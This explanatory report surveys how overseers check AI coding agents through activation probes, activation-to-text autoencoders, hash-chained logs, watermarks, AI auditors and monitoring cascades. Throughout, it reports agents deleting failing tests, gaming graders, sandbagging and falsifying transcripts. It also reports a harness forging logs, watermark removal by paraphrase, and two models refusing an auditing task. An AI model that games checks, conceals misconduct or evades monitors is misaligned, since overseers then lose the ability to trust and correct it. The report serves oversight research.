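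However, the warning comes very late. A probe fitted to the token just before the tool call had an AUC of 0.96 when applied one token earlier, 0.92 four tokens earlier and 0.77 sixteen tokens earlier. Software could use the score to pause the command, but no person could react in that time, so an overseer would see the score only as a stored result.

The errors suggest that the probe detects an intention to edit rather than the edit itself. Most false alarms were edits the agent tried but failed to make. Most misses were indirect edits, such as when the agent ran a script it had written several steps earlier. The probe also flagged 24 of 40 edits to files the agent had created, which the test counted as harmless.

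The probe also doesn't distinguish forbidden edits from permitted ones. In some runs Sarfati told the agent not to change any existing file, and it obeyed in all 2,110 commands, so the test included only overwrites that the agent was allowed to make. He recommends combining the probe with write-protected files or a snapshot, which would catch every change. A snapshot alone would show the overseer that the safety test had been deleted.

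Probes add more when ordinary software can't check for a property, such as cheating. Goodfire built probes for reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without doing what its designers wanted. The researchers started from a direction in the activations, which they found by comparing average activations on simple artificial examples of code. To learn what the direction represented, they looked for the internet texts that activated it most strongly. One described computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests, and another described an image-processing program that cheated by hiding information for later use.

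This is good evidence that the direction is related to gaming a measure. But those texts only describe cheating, so an honest agent reviewing another agent's cheating might activate the direction too. Goodfire reports that the probes generalise well beyond their training data. It also found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs by three leading open-weight models. Those figures include runs in which a model recited a solution from memory or reasoned about hidden tests, so they don't mean agents sabotage most of their tasks.

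### Probes outside their training data

A probe can also fail by detecting the situation instead of what the model is about to do in it. Fomin, David and LeVi found this in Llama-3.1-8B, in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*. Probes on the model's activations identified a prompt's topic almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's future behaviour reached an AUC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5 percentage points higher than that of always predicting the more common outcome. When they trained probes on one topic and applied them to another, five of the six combinations brought no improvement.

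*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) shows how much worse deception probes can perform outside the setting they were trained on. It compares probes trained elsewhere with probes trained on the target setting. The target settings were two insider-trading tasks and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

| Setting | AUC of a probe trained elsewhere | AUC of a probe trained on this setting |
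|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, "confirm" task | 0.874 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, "report" task | 0.706 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The activations evidently contained the information in all three settings, but the imported probes measured activations along the wrong direction. But to train the better probe, a company needs labelled examples of the deception it hopes to catch. It won't have them for rare or new kinds of misbehaviour, and will have to rely on an imported probe.

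The hardest test of probes so far concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. An overseer would want to know about this because a model may behave better in a test than in real use. Nobody can tell from outside whether a model has noticed a test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a model to put the sign § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, while leaving the subject out of its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from earlier activations.

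None of their ten probes did so reliably. The best had a median AUC of 0.661 over four sets of prompts. It reached 0.794 on ordinary user conversations and 0.850 on a set of reasoning problems, but was no better than chance on the other two. The researchers made four probes by contrasting prompts about tests with prompts about real use, and these had medians between 0.45 and 0.56. One of them scored 0.931 on the reasoning problems. However, every prompt in that set began with one of two words, and the word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973, so the probe may have learned nothing about awareness.

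The test was harsh in one respect, because the researchers fitted the probes on the original model and applied them to the retrained one. The § sign is also an imperfect label, because it tended to appear when a question looked like an exam question but not when a request looked like a trap. The low scores therefore don't prove that evaluation awareness is undetectable. They show that a probe that worked well elsewhere can be nearly useless on a new question, and that an overseer couldn't tell this from the score.

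Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that existing probe designs performed badly on inputs much longer than their training examples, and developed new designs that handle the change in length. Replacing the model can also invalidate a probe. Lee and Kondor (2026) explain in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that even two models with identical outputs may arrange their activations differently, so probe weights that fit one need converting before they work on the other.

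Ordinary running conditions are less of a problem. A busy server processes requests in batches of varying size and may round numbers differently from the machine used to train the probe. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured the effect with 768 probes on three small models. These differences changed 0.076% of the probes' classifications when the activations came from the prompt, and 2.8% when they came from text the model was generating.

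Most of that increase came from changes in the text. A tiny rounding difference can lead the model to choose a different word, which then changes the text that follows. Verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the words had diverged and in fewer than 0.2% where they still matched. The probes in this study detected spam and the sentiment of film reviews, so the figures for deception may differ. Even so, a company should store the score from the original run and not try to confirm a suspicious score by running the agent again, because the second run may produce a different report.

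Training can also make a model's internals reveal less to such checks. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* raises this worry about tools that turn activations into text.

### Activations turned into text

A probe tests for one property that someone chose in advance, whereas a natural language autoencoder describes an activation in words without being told what to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed the method at Anthropic, build the autoencoder from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a short text. The other, the reconstructor, predicts h from that text alone. Training reduces the squared distance between h and the prediction ĥ, ‖h − ĥ‖².

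To measure success, they use

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of h from the mean activation).

Always guessing the mean activation would give 0, and perfect reconstruction would give 1. Their autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The autoencoder's descriptions can reveal things that the model never wrote. In one case, a version of Claude was told to write a script without macros. It used a macro anyway and set a variable called No_macro_used to "True". The autoencoder's text described this as a trick to mislead a grader, a motive that appeared nowhere in the model's reasoning or answer. The overseer of the coding agent would want to know whether a passing check has a similar explanation.

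But the descriptions also contain made-up claims. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the autoencoder named a specific source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They could establish this only for claims about the text the model had read, which can be checked against that text, because there is no comparable record of what the model was thinking.

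Some claims about the model's thinking have indirect support. When Claude began a rhyming couplet, the descriptions suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then switched to a rhyme about a mouse about half the time. The description therefore captured something that influenced the output, at least in this example.

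Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a description is true. Similarly, a library's shelf mark leads to exactly one book but contains little information about the story.

The verbaliser first learns from summaries in which another Claude model guesses what a language model would be thinking about while reading a text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* replaced these guesses with entirely implausible ones. After training, the autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Nobody would deliberately start from such guesses, but the experiment shows that a high reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that the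 text is accurate, and that normal descriptions may sound sensible partly because the initial guesses did.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) changed the training so that a description has to match a range of possible activations instead of a single one, which slowed the growth of invented details in three families of models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reduced false claims with several changes to the method, including the use of more than one layer. It also found that prolonged training can make autoencoders worse at some auditing tasks.

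In practice, the overseer also has to choose which activations to describe. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce some five million tokens of text. But the selection can miss what matters. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens per transcript to look for evaluation awareness, they found less of it in one test than the model had openly expressed in its reasoning.

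An overseer who inspects internals through an autoencoder still reads a fluent text before the outputs, and that text may contain invented details. If the description includes a wish to hide a failing test, the overseer may read the log with that motive in mind, much as they might have read it with the agent's own claims in mind. They can easily check the log to see whether the agent deleted a test, but the log can't show whether the agent hoped that nobody would notice.

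## Provenance checks and automated readers

A probe's score doesn't show whether the overseer's test log is genuine. A provenance check compares records without interpreting them, so it can help settle that before anyone reads the report. An AI system can also read the report and the log for the overseer. That saves more time, but text that might mislead the overseer can mislead the AI too.

### What a provenance check can establish

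In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) argues that nobody can check a claim about an agent until it specifies four things: the policy it refers to, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, and who writes those records. "Our agent is safe" fails this requirement, while "The code submitted on Friday is the code that passed all 212 tests on our server" comes much closer to meeting it.

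Suppose the company places a recording program between the agent and the model. The program stores every request and reply, so its records show which version of the model wrote the report, what prompt it received and which tools it could use. Software can compare these details with the versions the company approved. It can also compare fingerprints of the code the server tested and the code the agent submitted. If the two differ, the agent changed the code after the test, as some builders in *AgentSWE* did.

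The records may support a claim, contradict it or leave it undecidable. One unapproved action is enough to contradict the claim that a person approved every action. To support that claim, the company needs evidence that its records include every action. A settings file that requires approval isn't enough, because it shows only what should have happened. Zhao recommends reporting the claim as undecidable if a record is missing, and naming the record that would have settled it.

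### A signed log, step by step

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. Changing one character gives a completely different fingerprint, and a good hash function makes it infeasible to find other data with the same one. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system that controls what agents may do, calculates the fingerprint of each log entry as

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, eₙ),

where H is the hash function, n is the entry's number, eₙ is its content and hₙ₋₁ is the fingerprint of the previous entry.

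Suppose the coding agent's log has three entries:

1. The server ran the tests: 211 passed, 1 failed.
2. The agent edited the code.
3. The agent submitted the code and its report.

To verify the log, a program recalculates each fingerprint in turn and reports the first mismatch. If someone changes entry 1 to "212 passed", its stored fingerprint no longer matches. If they replace that fingerprint as well, entry 2's fingerprint no longer matches, because it was calculated using entry 1's old fingerprint. Deleting entry 2 breaks the chain and leaves a gap in the numbering.

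A forger who can rewrite the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint. To prevent this, the recording program can sign each entry with a secret key, which the forger would need to produce valid replacements. The company can also regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outside party. Even a forger with the key couldn't then make a rewritten log match the fingerprints held outside. Those fingerprints can also reveal that someone has cut off the end of the log, which the chain alone wouldn't show because the shorter version is still valid.

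*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested five kinds of tampering on logs protected by a secret key, 100 times each, and detected all 500 attempts, as expected from the mathematics. The tests didn't include deleting the last entries or forging entries with the key.

### Who writes the log

A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the program wrote it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with a harness, the software that runs an agent and usually writes its log. They gave the harness a hash chain and made it falsify its log during 28 runs. In half of the runs it left out one of the model's replies, and in the other half it added a sentence the model had never written, but the chain verified in all 28.

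Logs can also be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects replies that contain several tool calls at once, and it recorded neither the reply nor the rejection, so its logs were missing some tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record outsiders could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

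Their remedy is a second log, written by a separate program. It records the harness's traffic with the model, the processes that run on the machine, and the files that change. Comparing the two logs reveals what the harness left out or made up. In a test with rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. An earlier test caught 109 of 115, but the rules set beforehand wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs, mostly because of one harmless condition. A company would therefore have to adjust the rules to its own harness before relying on them. The runs lasted at most seven minutes, while the coding agent worked for hours.

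The second log has to cover the machine as well as the conversation. In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues set the harness to change any failing test results into passing ones before the model saw them. The model would then report a pass in good faith, and the record of its conversation would support it. But the second log had also stored the number a program returns when it finishes to signal success or failure, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where tests had failed.

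Agents may also tamper with records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Rein (2026) concludes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that companies should treat transcripts as untrusted input and treat the systems that record and display them as critical to security.

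Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, reach a similar conclusion with an economic model. In their model, rare random audits can deter misconduct if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it and agents can't learn in advance which actions will be audited. If agents can erase the evidence, the company has to reduce what they gain from misconduct or make concealment harder. The result is theoretical and assumes that agents respond to incentives, but it gives companies a reason to secure the log before they spend more on reading it.

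### Watermarks and content credentials

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required AI providers to mark the content their systems generate. Claude models released after that date watermark their text with a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that when several words would do equally well, a secret key and the preceding few words determine which one is chosen, instead of an ordinary random number. Anyone with the key can later check whether the word choices in a text fit it.

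A simplified version shows why length matters. Suppose the key favours half of the possible words at each step. Ordinary text will contain about 50% favoured words, and watermarked text perhaps 55%. In a text of N words, the share varies by chance by about √(0.25/N). This is 3.5 percentage points for 200 words, so a share of 55% could easily be luck. For 800 words it is 1.8 points, so luck is unlikely to explain a share of 55%.

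In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. At a 1% false alarm rate, their detector recognised 39% of 200-token watermarked passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token ones. On code, its AUC was 0.55 for one model and 0.57 for the other, barely better than guessing. Code leaves little freedom in the choice of words, and over a quarter of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. Anthropic's own system may work better, but outsiders can't test it.

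Rewording removes most watermarks. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), 58 of the 59 texts with a detectable SynthID watermark lost it after being paraphrased.

The coding agent's overseer already knows that an AI wrote the report, so a watermark adds little. It might help if the agent passed off its own text as a person's approval, but a line such as "Reviewed, fine to deploy" is too short to test for a watermark. Zhao's alternative is a separate server that records which person approved exactly which action.

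A content credential is a signed note in a file's metadata that describes how someone made or edited it. Anthropic attaches these notes to images and some other files, following an industry standard called C2PA. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found serious flaws in the standard. People can replace a file's timestamp without detection, and approved checking tools sometimes disagree. In one case, someone used a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. After Nikon revoked the camera's certificate, one tool still reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid. The underlying cryptography is sound, so better rules could fix these problems, but the researchers advise against relying on C2PA for legal evidence or journalism yet.

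Even perfect credentials, logs and watermarks can't show whether the content is true or whether the agent meant well. A valid signature shows who signed the metadata and that nobody has changed it since, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out, but the signer may have signed a falsehood. Similarly, a genuine, complete transcript can contain a green tick next to a test that the agent deleted.

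### The case for checking provenance first

The overseer has the strongest reason to start by comparing fingerprints and verifying the log. Neither check requires judging the content, so a persuasive report can't influence the result. The results are also hard to misread, because the submitted code either matches the tested code or doesn't. This argument doesn't apply to watermarks, because their detectors give only a probability.

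Later checks also depend on the result of the provenance check. A probe fitted to one version of the model may not work on another, and anyone who reads an altered log is judging events that didn't happen.

Like the news about the test machine's clock, the log's integrity is relevant in the forensic sense, so learning about it first does no harm. An intact log might show 212 passes with probability 0.99 if the final code passed and 0.01 if it failed, which would make that result strong evidence that the code passed. If the agent could have edited the log, the probability of seeing 212 passes despite a failure might be 0.5, and the result would be only about twice as likely if the code passed as if it failed.

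The company should still word the result narrowly, because an overseer may take a badge reading "Verified" to mean that the report is true. The wording "The submitted code matches the code the server tested" is less likely to be misread that way.

### How reliably AI reads for the overseer

Hall and Thompson tested AI auditors on METR's transcripts of agents working on its own test tasks. METR's human reviewers had labelled the transcripts for misbehaviour. The auditors included GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. Two other Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused the task. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

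These hit rates may not hold for an agent that hides what it is doing. In one case that every auditor caught, an agent had rewritten the function that scored its work and explained in its chain of thought how this would fool the scorer. Most of the sandbagging was artificial, because the researchers who built the collection had told models to sabotage their tasks and then edited those instructions out of the reasoning. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research in which monitoring could fail when the reasoning was the main clue.

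As with probes, most flags are false alarms when misbehaviour is rare. If 2% of 10,000 sessions are bad, an auditor that catches 98% of them and has a 5% false alarm rate raises 196 correct flags and 490 false ones. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches in the study. Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested aren't suitable where a company must catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

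The estimate can be good even when many individual flags are wrong. If h is the hit rate, f the false alarm rate and q the share of sessions flagged, the share of bad sessions is

p = (q − f)/(h − f).

In the example, the auditor flags 686 of 10,000 sessions, so p = (0.0686 − 0.05)/(0.98 − 0.05) = 0.02, which is correct. This works only if the company knows h and f for its own agents. If the true false alarm rate were 6%, using 5% in the calculation would give an estimate of about 3%.

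AI readers are much worse at noticing that a record is false. Dai and colleagues gave three AI readers a set of agent logs, some of which had been carefully altered in one place. The best reader spotted 49% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered ones. Another spotted 85% but wrongly flagged 42%. People deciding by majority in groups of three spotted 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. The researchers had chosen alterations that a strong model couldn't detect even with the original beside them, so clumsier forgeries should be easier to spot. Still, comparing two logs works so much better that a company has no reason to use an AI reader for this.

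### How the text can sway an AI reader

METR's investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the AI reader didn't make clear that this was malicious. A second AI reader suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the submission. METR didn't measure how often this happened, but its investigators worried that the summaries had given them too charitable a picture.

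An AI reader can also raise false alarms. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained AI auditors to question other models and uncover hidden behaviour. When the reward depended on how concerning the findings looked, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming ones. Comparing pairs of investigations gave a more robust reward, but the researchers also had to include harmless models in training to keep false alarms low.

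Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in a 2024 paper, cited by Dai and colleagues, that language models judging text tend to recognise and favour their own writing. A model might therefore be lenient towards an agent built on the same model, though favouring its writing doesn't necessarily mean excusing its misconduct. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether models audit others from the same company fairly, but their October results don't cover this. Until someone tests it, using a reader from a different developer is a sensible precaution.

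### What the AI reader passes on

An AI reader can give the overseer a verdict, a score, a quotation or a summary. These expose the overseer to different amounts of the agent's output and of the reader's opinion.

| Form | What the overseer sees of the output | What the overseer sees of the reader's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Nothing | The verdict |
| Score | Nothing | The verdict and its strength |
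| Quotation | A few lines | Which lines it considers important |
| Summary | The main claims, in other words | Its selection, emphasis and interpretation |

A pass-or-fail result shields the overseer from the agent's prose, but it doesn't show whether the case was close. Google's watermark detector partly avoids this by adding a third result, "uncertain". A score gives more detail, but it means little unless the overseer knows how often reports with that score turn out to be bad.

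Scores may be more useful for choosing what people read. In an experiment at Anthropic, an automated auditor working alone identified only one of three models that sabotaged their work. A human auditor found the evidence needed to catch the other two by reading some of the transcripts that scored highest for concerning behaviour. This shows that the method can work, but three models are too few to show how often it will.

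In Dai and colleagues' study, 4% to 15% of the passages that AI readers cited didn't exist in the material. A program can easily check each quotation against the log and discard the invented ones. It can also label each passage with its source, which matters because a line from the test server is better evidence than the agent's account of the same test. But a genuine quotation can mislead if the reader omits its context, for example by quoting a test failure but not a later run in which the test passed.

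A summary saves the most reading when a transcript runs to millions of tokens, but the overseer can't check it without going back to the transcript. The summary may also repeat the agent's excuses in the AI reader's more neutral voice, so that they no longer look like excuses. For the coding agent, a short quotation such as "Entry 1: 211 passed, 1 failed", with a link to the log, would usually be enough. The overseer could open the log, find no later test run, and reject the work without reading the agent's report.

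## How AI companies order their checks

A company that runs thousands of agents can't open every log, so it may set up a cascade, a series of checks in which each passes only suspicious cases to the next, more expensive one. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all described cascades that start with probes and use language models later, though only OpenAI's ends with human reviewers.

### OpenAI's five stages

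In March 2026, OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents by reading text. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system built with the GPT-5.4 Thinking model that reviewed sessions after they ended. The system read the agents' tool use and reasoning, looked for behaviour that conflicted with the user's intent or company rules, and sent suspicious cases to people.

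The system OpenAI described in October has five stages: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. The probes check the model's internal activity at every token it produces and escalate worrying signals, according to *Rogue AI agents*, an essay by a researcher who studies models' internals.

In the coding case, such a cascade might begin when the probe's score jumps as the agent starts the command that deletes the failing test. Software would then send that part of the session to the reviewer, a language model that judges whether the deletion looks legitimate. If it doesn't, an investigative agent would look for evidence elsewhere, such as in the task's instructions and the earlier test results. A further automated investigation would check whether the agent has deleted tests in other sessions. A person would get the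 case only after these steps and would mostly read an account of the evidence put together by language models, so "internals first" would no longer describe what the person reads.

Probes haven't replaced reading text. Lehane explained in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that OpenAI introduced monitoring of all full trajectories (complete records of an agent's run), including chains of thought, for its Astra model. A language model that reads every trajectory can catch a case that the probes missed. It would never see that case if it read only what the probes flagged, even if the problem was obvious in the text.

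### Two cascades against misuse

Anthropic and Google DeepMind built their cascades for a different problem, which is users asking a model for dangerous help. This can happen even when the model isn't deceiving anyone.

Anthropic's system guards mainly against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its first version used separate classifiers for the user's message and the model's answer. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%, but it raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

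Anthropic's researchers built a classifier that reads the question and answer together, because an answer can look harmless on its own. In tests with human attackers, it more than halved the number of successful jailbreaks but needed 50% more computation. The researchers more than offset this increase by putting a linear probe in front. The probe scores every exchange and sends only those it flags to a second stage, which combines a probe with the larger classifier. The whole cascade adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

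The first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because its flags lead to another check instead of a refusal. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes the system, reports a final flag rate of 0.05%, or 500 exchanges per million. The earlier system's rate was 3,800 per million. The researchers measured the new rate in a shadow deployment, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on it. Since the figure counts every flag, right or wrong, the false alarm rate can't be noticeably higher than 0.05%.

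The hit rate, the share of harmful requests the system catches, is harder to establish. Testers made 198,000 attempts to get past the system and found one high-risk vulnerability. This is encouraging, but a single vulnerability could let through many requests, so the result doesn't show what the hit rate would be in ordinary use.

Kramár and colleagues built a cascade for Google DeepMind's Gemini that can skip the language model for both low and high scores. Let p be the probe's score, and let τ₁ and τ₂ be a lower and an upper threshold:

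- If p ≤ τ₁, the system accepts the prompt.
- If τ₁ < p < τ₂, a language model decides.
- If p ≥ τ₂, the system flags the prompt.

With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9, for example, a prompt that scores 0.03 goes through and one that scores 0.97 is flagged. A language model reads only the prompts in between, such as one that scores 0.5. In Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, even the most suspicious exchange gets a second check.

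Kramár and colleagues tested their cascade on requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to recognise because people who defend computer systems ask similar questions. They calculated the error rate as a weighted combination of misses and false alarms, with most weight on false alarms in ordinary traffic. A cascade that consulted the language model on 8% of prompts had a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone. The probe alone cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model, and a cascade could achieve a lower error rate than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. The margins of error for the error rate were wide, so the savings are better established than the gain in accuracy.

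This design depends on the probe giving middling scores to the prompts it is likely to misclassify. If an unfamiliar prompt gets an extreme score, it never reaches the language model, even though language models handle unfamiliar material better than probes do.

The error rates of these cascades may not apply to the coding agent. Probes easily detect differences in subject, and a request for help with a nuclear weapon usually differs in subject from a harmless request, whereas a false report about safety tests has the same subject as a true one. The cyberattack prompts are a closer match in this respect, but in both systems the danger comes from what a user wants, while the coding agent's overseer needs to know what the agent did.

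### What a cascade catches

Suppose a company's agents produce one million outputs, of which 200 are bad. A probe flags 1% of the outputs, and a language model reads those and passes 5% of them to people, who read all 500. The probe catches 90% of the bad outputs, the language model catches 80% of the bad ones that reach it, and people catch 90% of the bad ones that reach them.

| Check | Outputs checked | Bad outputs among them | Bad outputs missed |
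|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 1,000,000 | 200 | 20 |
| Language model | 10,000 | 180 | 36 |
| People | 500 | 144 | 14 |

The cascade as a whole catches

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648,

or about 65% of the bad outputs. It makes people's time much more productive, because more than one in four of the outputs they read is bad, compared with one in 5,000 at the start. But it misses 70 bad outputs, and no person ever sees 56 of them. Even perfect human reviewers would raise the share caught only to 72%.

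The company could lower the probe's threshold. Suppose the probe then flags 3% of outputs and catches 97% of the bad ones, while the language model's hit rate and false alarm rate stay the same. People would catch about ten more bad outputs, but they would have to read about 1,240 cases instead of 500.

The company rejects an output only if the probe, the language model and the person all flag it. If each verdict depends only on the output, changing the order of the checks would change the cost but not which outputs the company rejects. The order can affect rejections if the language model or the person sees earlier verdicts, because those verdicts can influence the decision.

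The order of the checks greatly affects their total cost. Suppose a company has a million outputs to check, and each one costs a thousandth of a cent to score with a probe, one cent for a language model to read and $10 for a person to read. If the company uses the probe first, the language model second and people last, it pays $10 for the probe, $100 for the language model and $5,000 for the people, or $5,110 in total. Swapping the probe and the language model would raise the total to about $15,000. Having people read everything first would raise it to over $10 million.

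More generally, suppose check A costs a per output and flags a share s of all outputs, while check B costs b and flags a share t. Running A first costs a + sb per output, and running B first costs b + ta. A should therefore go first if

a/(1 − s) < b/(1 − t).

Each side of the formula is the cost of a check divided by the share of outputs it clears. Hit rates aren't included, so a probe can come first just because it costs little to run, even if it is the least accurate check in the series.

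No ordering of the checks can make up for one that misses too much, and a company can't tell from the flagged cases how many bad outputs its probe has missed. In the example, a random sample of 10,000 unread outputs would contain about 0.5 bad outputs on average, so auditing ordinary traffic is a slow way to find misses when bad outputs are rare. OpenAI also tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, where the testers can know in advance what the monitors should find.

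Another way to reduce misses is to accept a flag from either check. Anthropic found that its probe and its classifier each catch cases the other misses. In a strict cascade, the classifier never runs on the cases that only it would catch. If two checks make their mistakes independently and have hit rates of 90% and 80%, requiring both to flag an output catches 72% of the bad ones, while accepting a flag from either catches 98%. But the company would then have to run both checks on everything and handle both sets of false alarms. Anthropic compromises by combining the probe and the classifier in its second stage.

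### Probes that halt the model and probes that run alongside it

An inline probe can stop the model because the software waits for the probe's score before letting the model continue. A parallel probe sends its score to a file or a reviewer while the model keeps running.

Kramár and colleagues describe inline use, in which the system can respond with a safeguard instead of letting the model continue if the probe's score passes a threshold. Because their probe reads the prompt, this can happen before the model writes anything. Anthropic's shadow deployment ran in parallel, although the company designed the system to block answers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate measures.

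Whether a probe runs inline or in parallel can determine whether a correct flag comes in time to stop an agent. Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test and deploys the code ten seconds later, but a language model needs thirty seconds to review a flag. If the probe runs in parallel, the code is already running when the review ends, whereas an inline probe allows the software to hold the deletion until the reviewer has decided.

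Holding actions for review delays the agent. If the probe flags 1% of actions and each review takes thirty seconds, the average delay is 0.3 seconds per action, which few users would mind. But if each flag stopped the agent until a person could look at it, an agent that took 300 actions in a task would stop about three times, usually for no good reason. An inline probe therefore works better when a fast second check reviews its flags.

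Halting an agent can also reveal to the overseer that the screen flagged it. If the reviewer clears the action and the agent carries on, the company can hide the flag until the overseer has recorded a judgement. But if the agent stays stopped, the overseer can infer the flag from the unfinished work. A company therefore can't keep the screen's result hidden in the most serious cases, where it most needs to stop the agent.

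### Why probes go first

Companies that start with probes usually do so because probes cost less to run. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that using its smaller model Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would raise running costs by about 25%. Kramár and colleagues point out that a monitor as capable as the model it checks could double running costs. A probe is much cheaper because it reuses activations the model computes anyway.

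People can't read everything either. Goodfire mentions an Anthropic investigation of security incidents that covered 481 million transcripts. Even at only about 2,000 tokens each, reading them all would be like reading *War and Peace* more than a million times. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but its arithmetic is right.

Another reason is speed. Goodfire argues that a second language model is too slow and expensive to judge everything, whereas probes could detect cheating as it happens and pause the training run. Developers could then fix the faulty task that encouraged the cheating before resuming training.

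Anthropic also argues that a model's internals are harder for an attacker to manipulate than its output, and that probes add information the classifier lacks. These are reasons to use a probe somewhere in the system, but not to run it first. Anthropic runs it first because it takes little compute.

Anthropic never gives protecting human judgement as a reason for the order of its checks. Neither its cascade nor Google DeepMind's includes a human reader. OpenAI's ends with people, but the company's stated purpose is to let them step in before an incident escalates. The three systems are good evidence that starting with probes saves money and time, but not that it improves anyone's judgement.

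### When the written reasoning reveals less

Another argument for inspecting internals is that models' text may reveal less than it used to. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that leading models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable, and that longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor. Monitors that read the chain of thought also outperformed those that saw only a model's actions, but some of that advantage will disappear if models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

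The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests new models, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

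One of AISI's tests measured how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take the student up to about six minutes.

Anthropic has seen a similar change in its own models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has reported that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey concludes that it has become more urgent to develop and deploy monitors that read activations.

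The maths results show that a model could leave important reasoning unwritten, but not how often it does so when it misbehaves. Solving an equation silently may be quite different from silently deciding to delete a test. When text is less informative, internals become more useful only if the tools for reading them work. AISI's primer says that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. *Rogue AI agents* treats it as an open question whether internal signals catch failures that existing monitors miss. It cites AISI research on sandbagging in which probes did well at first, while a text monitor got worse as the tasks became harder. In later experiments with larger models and harder tasks, the probes got worse too.

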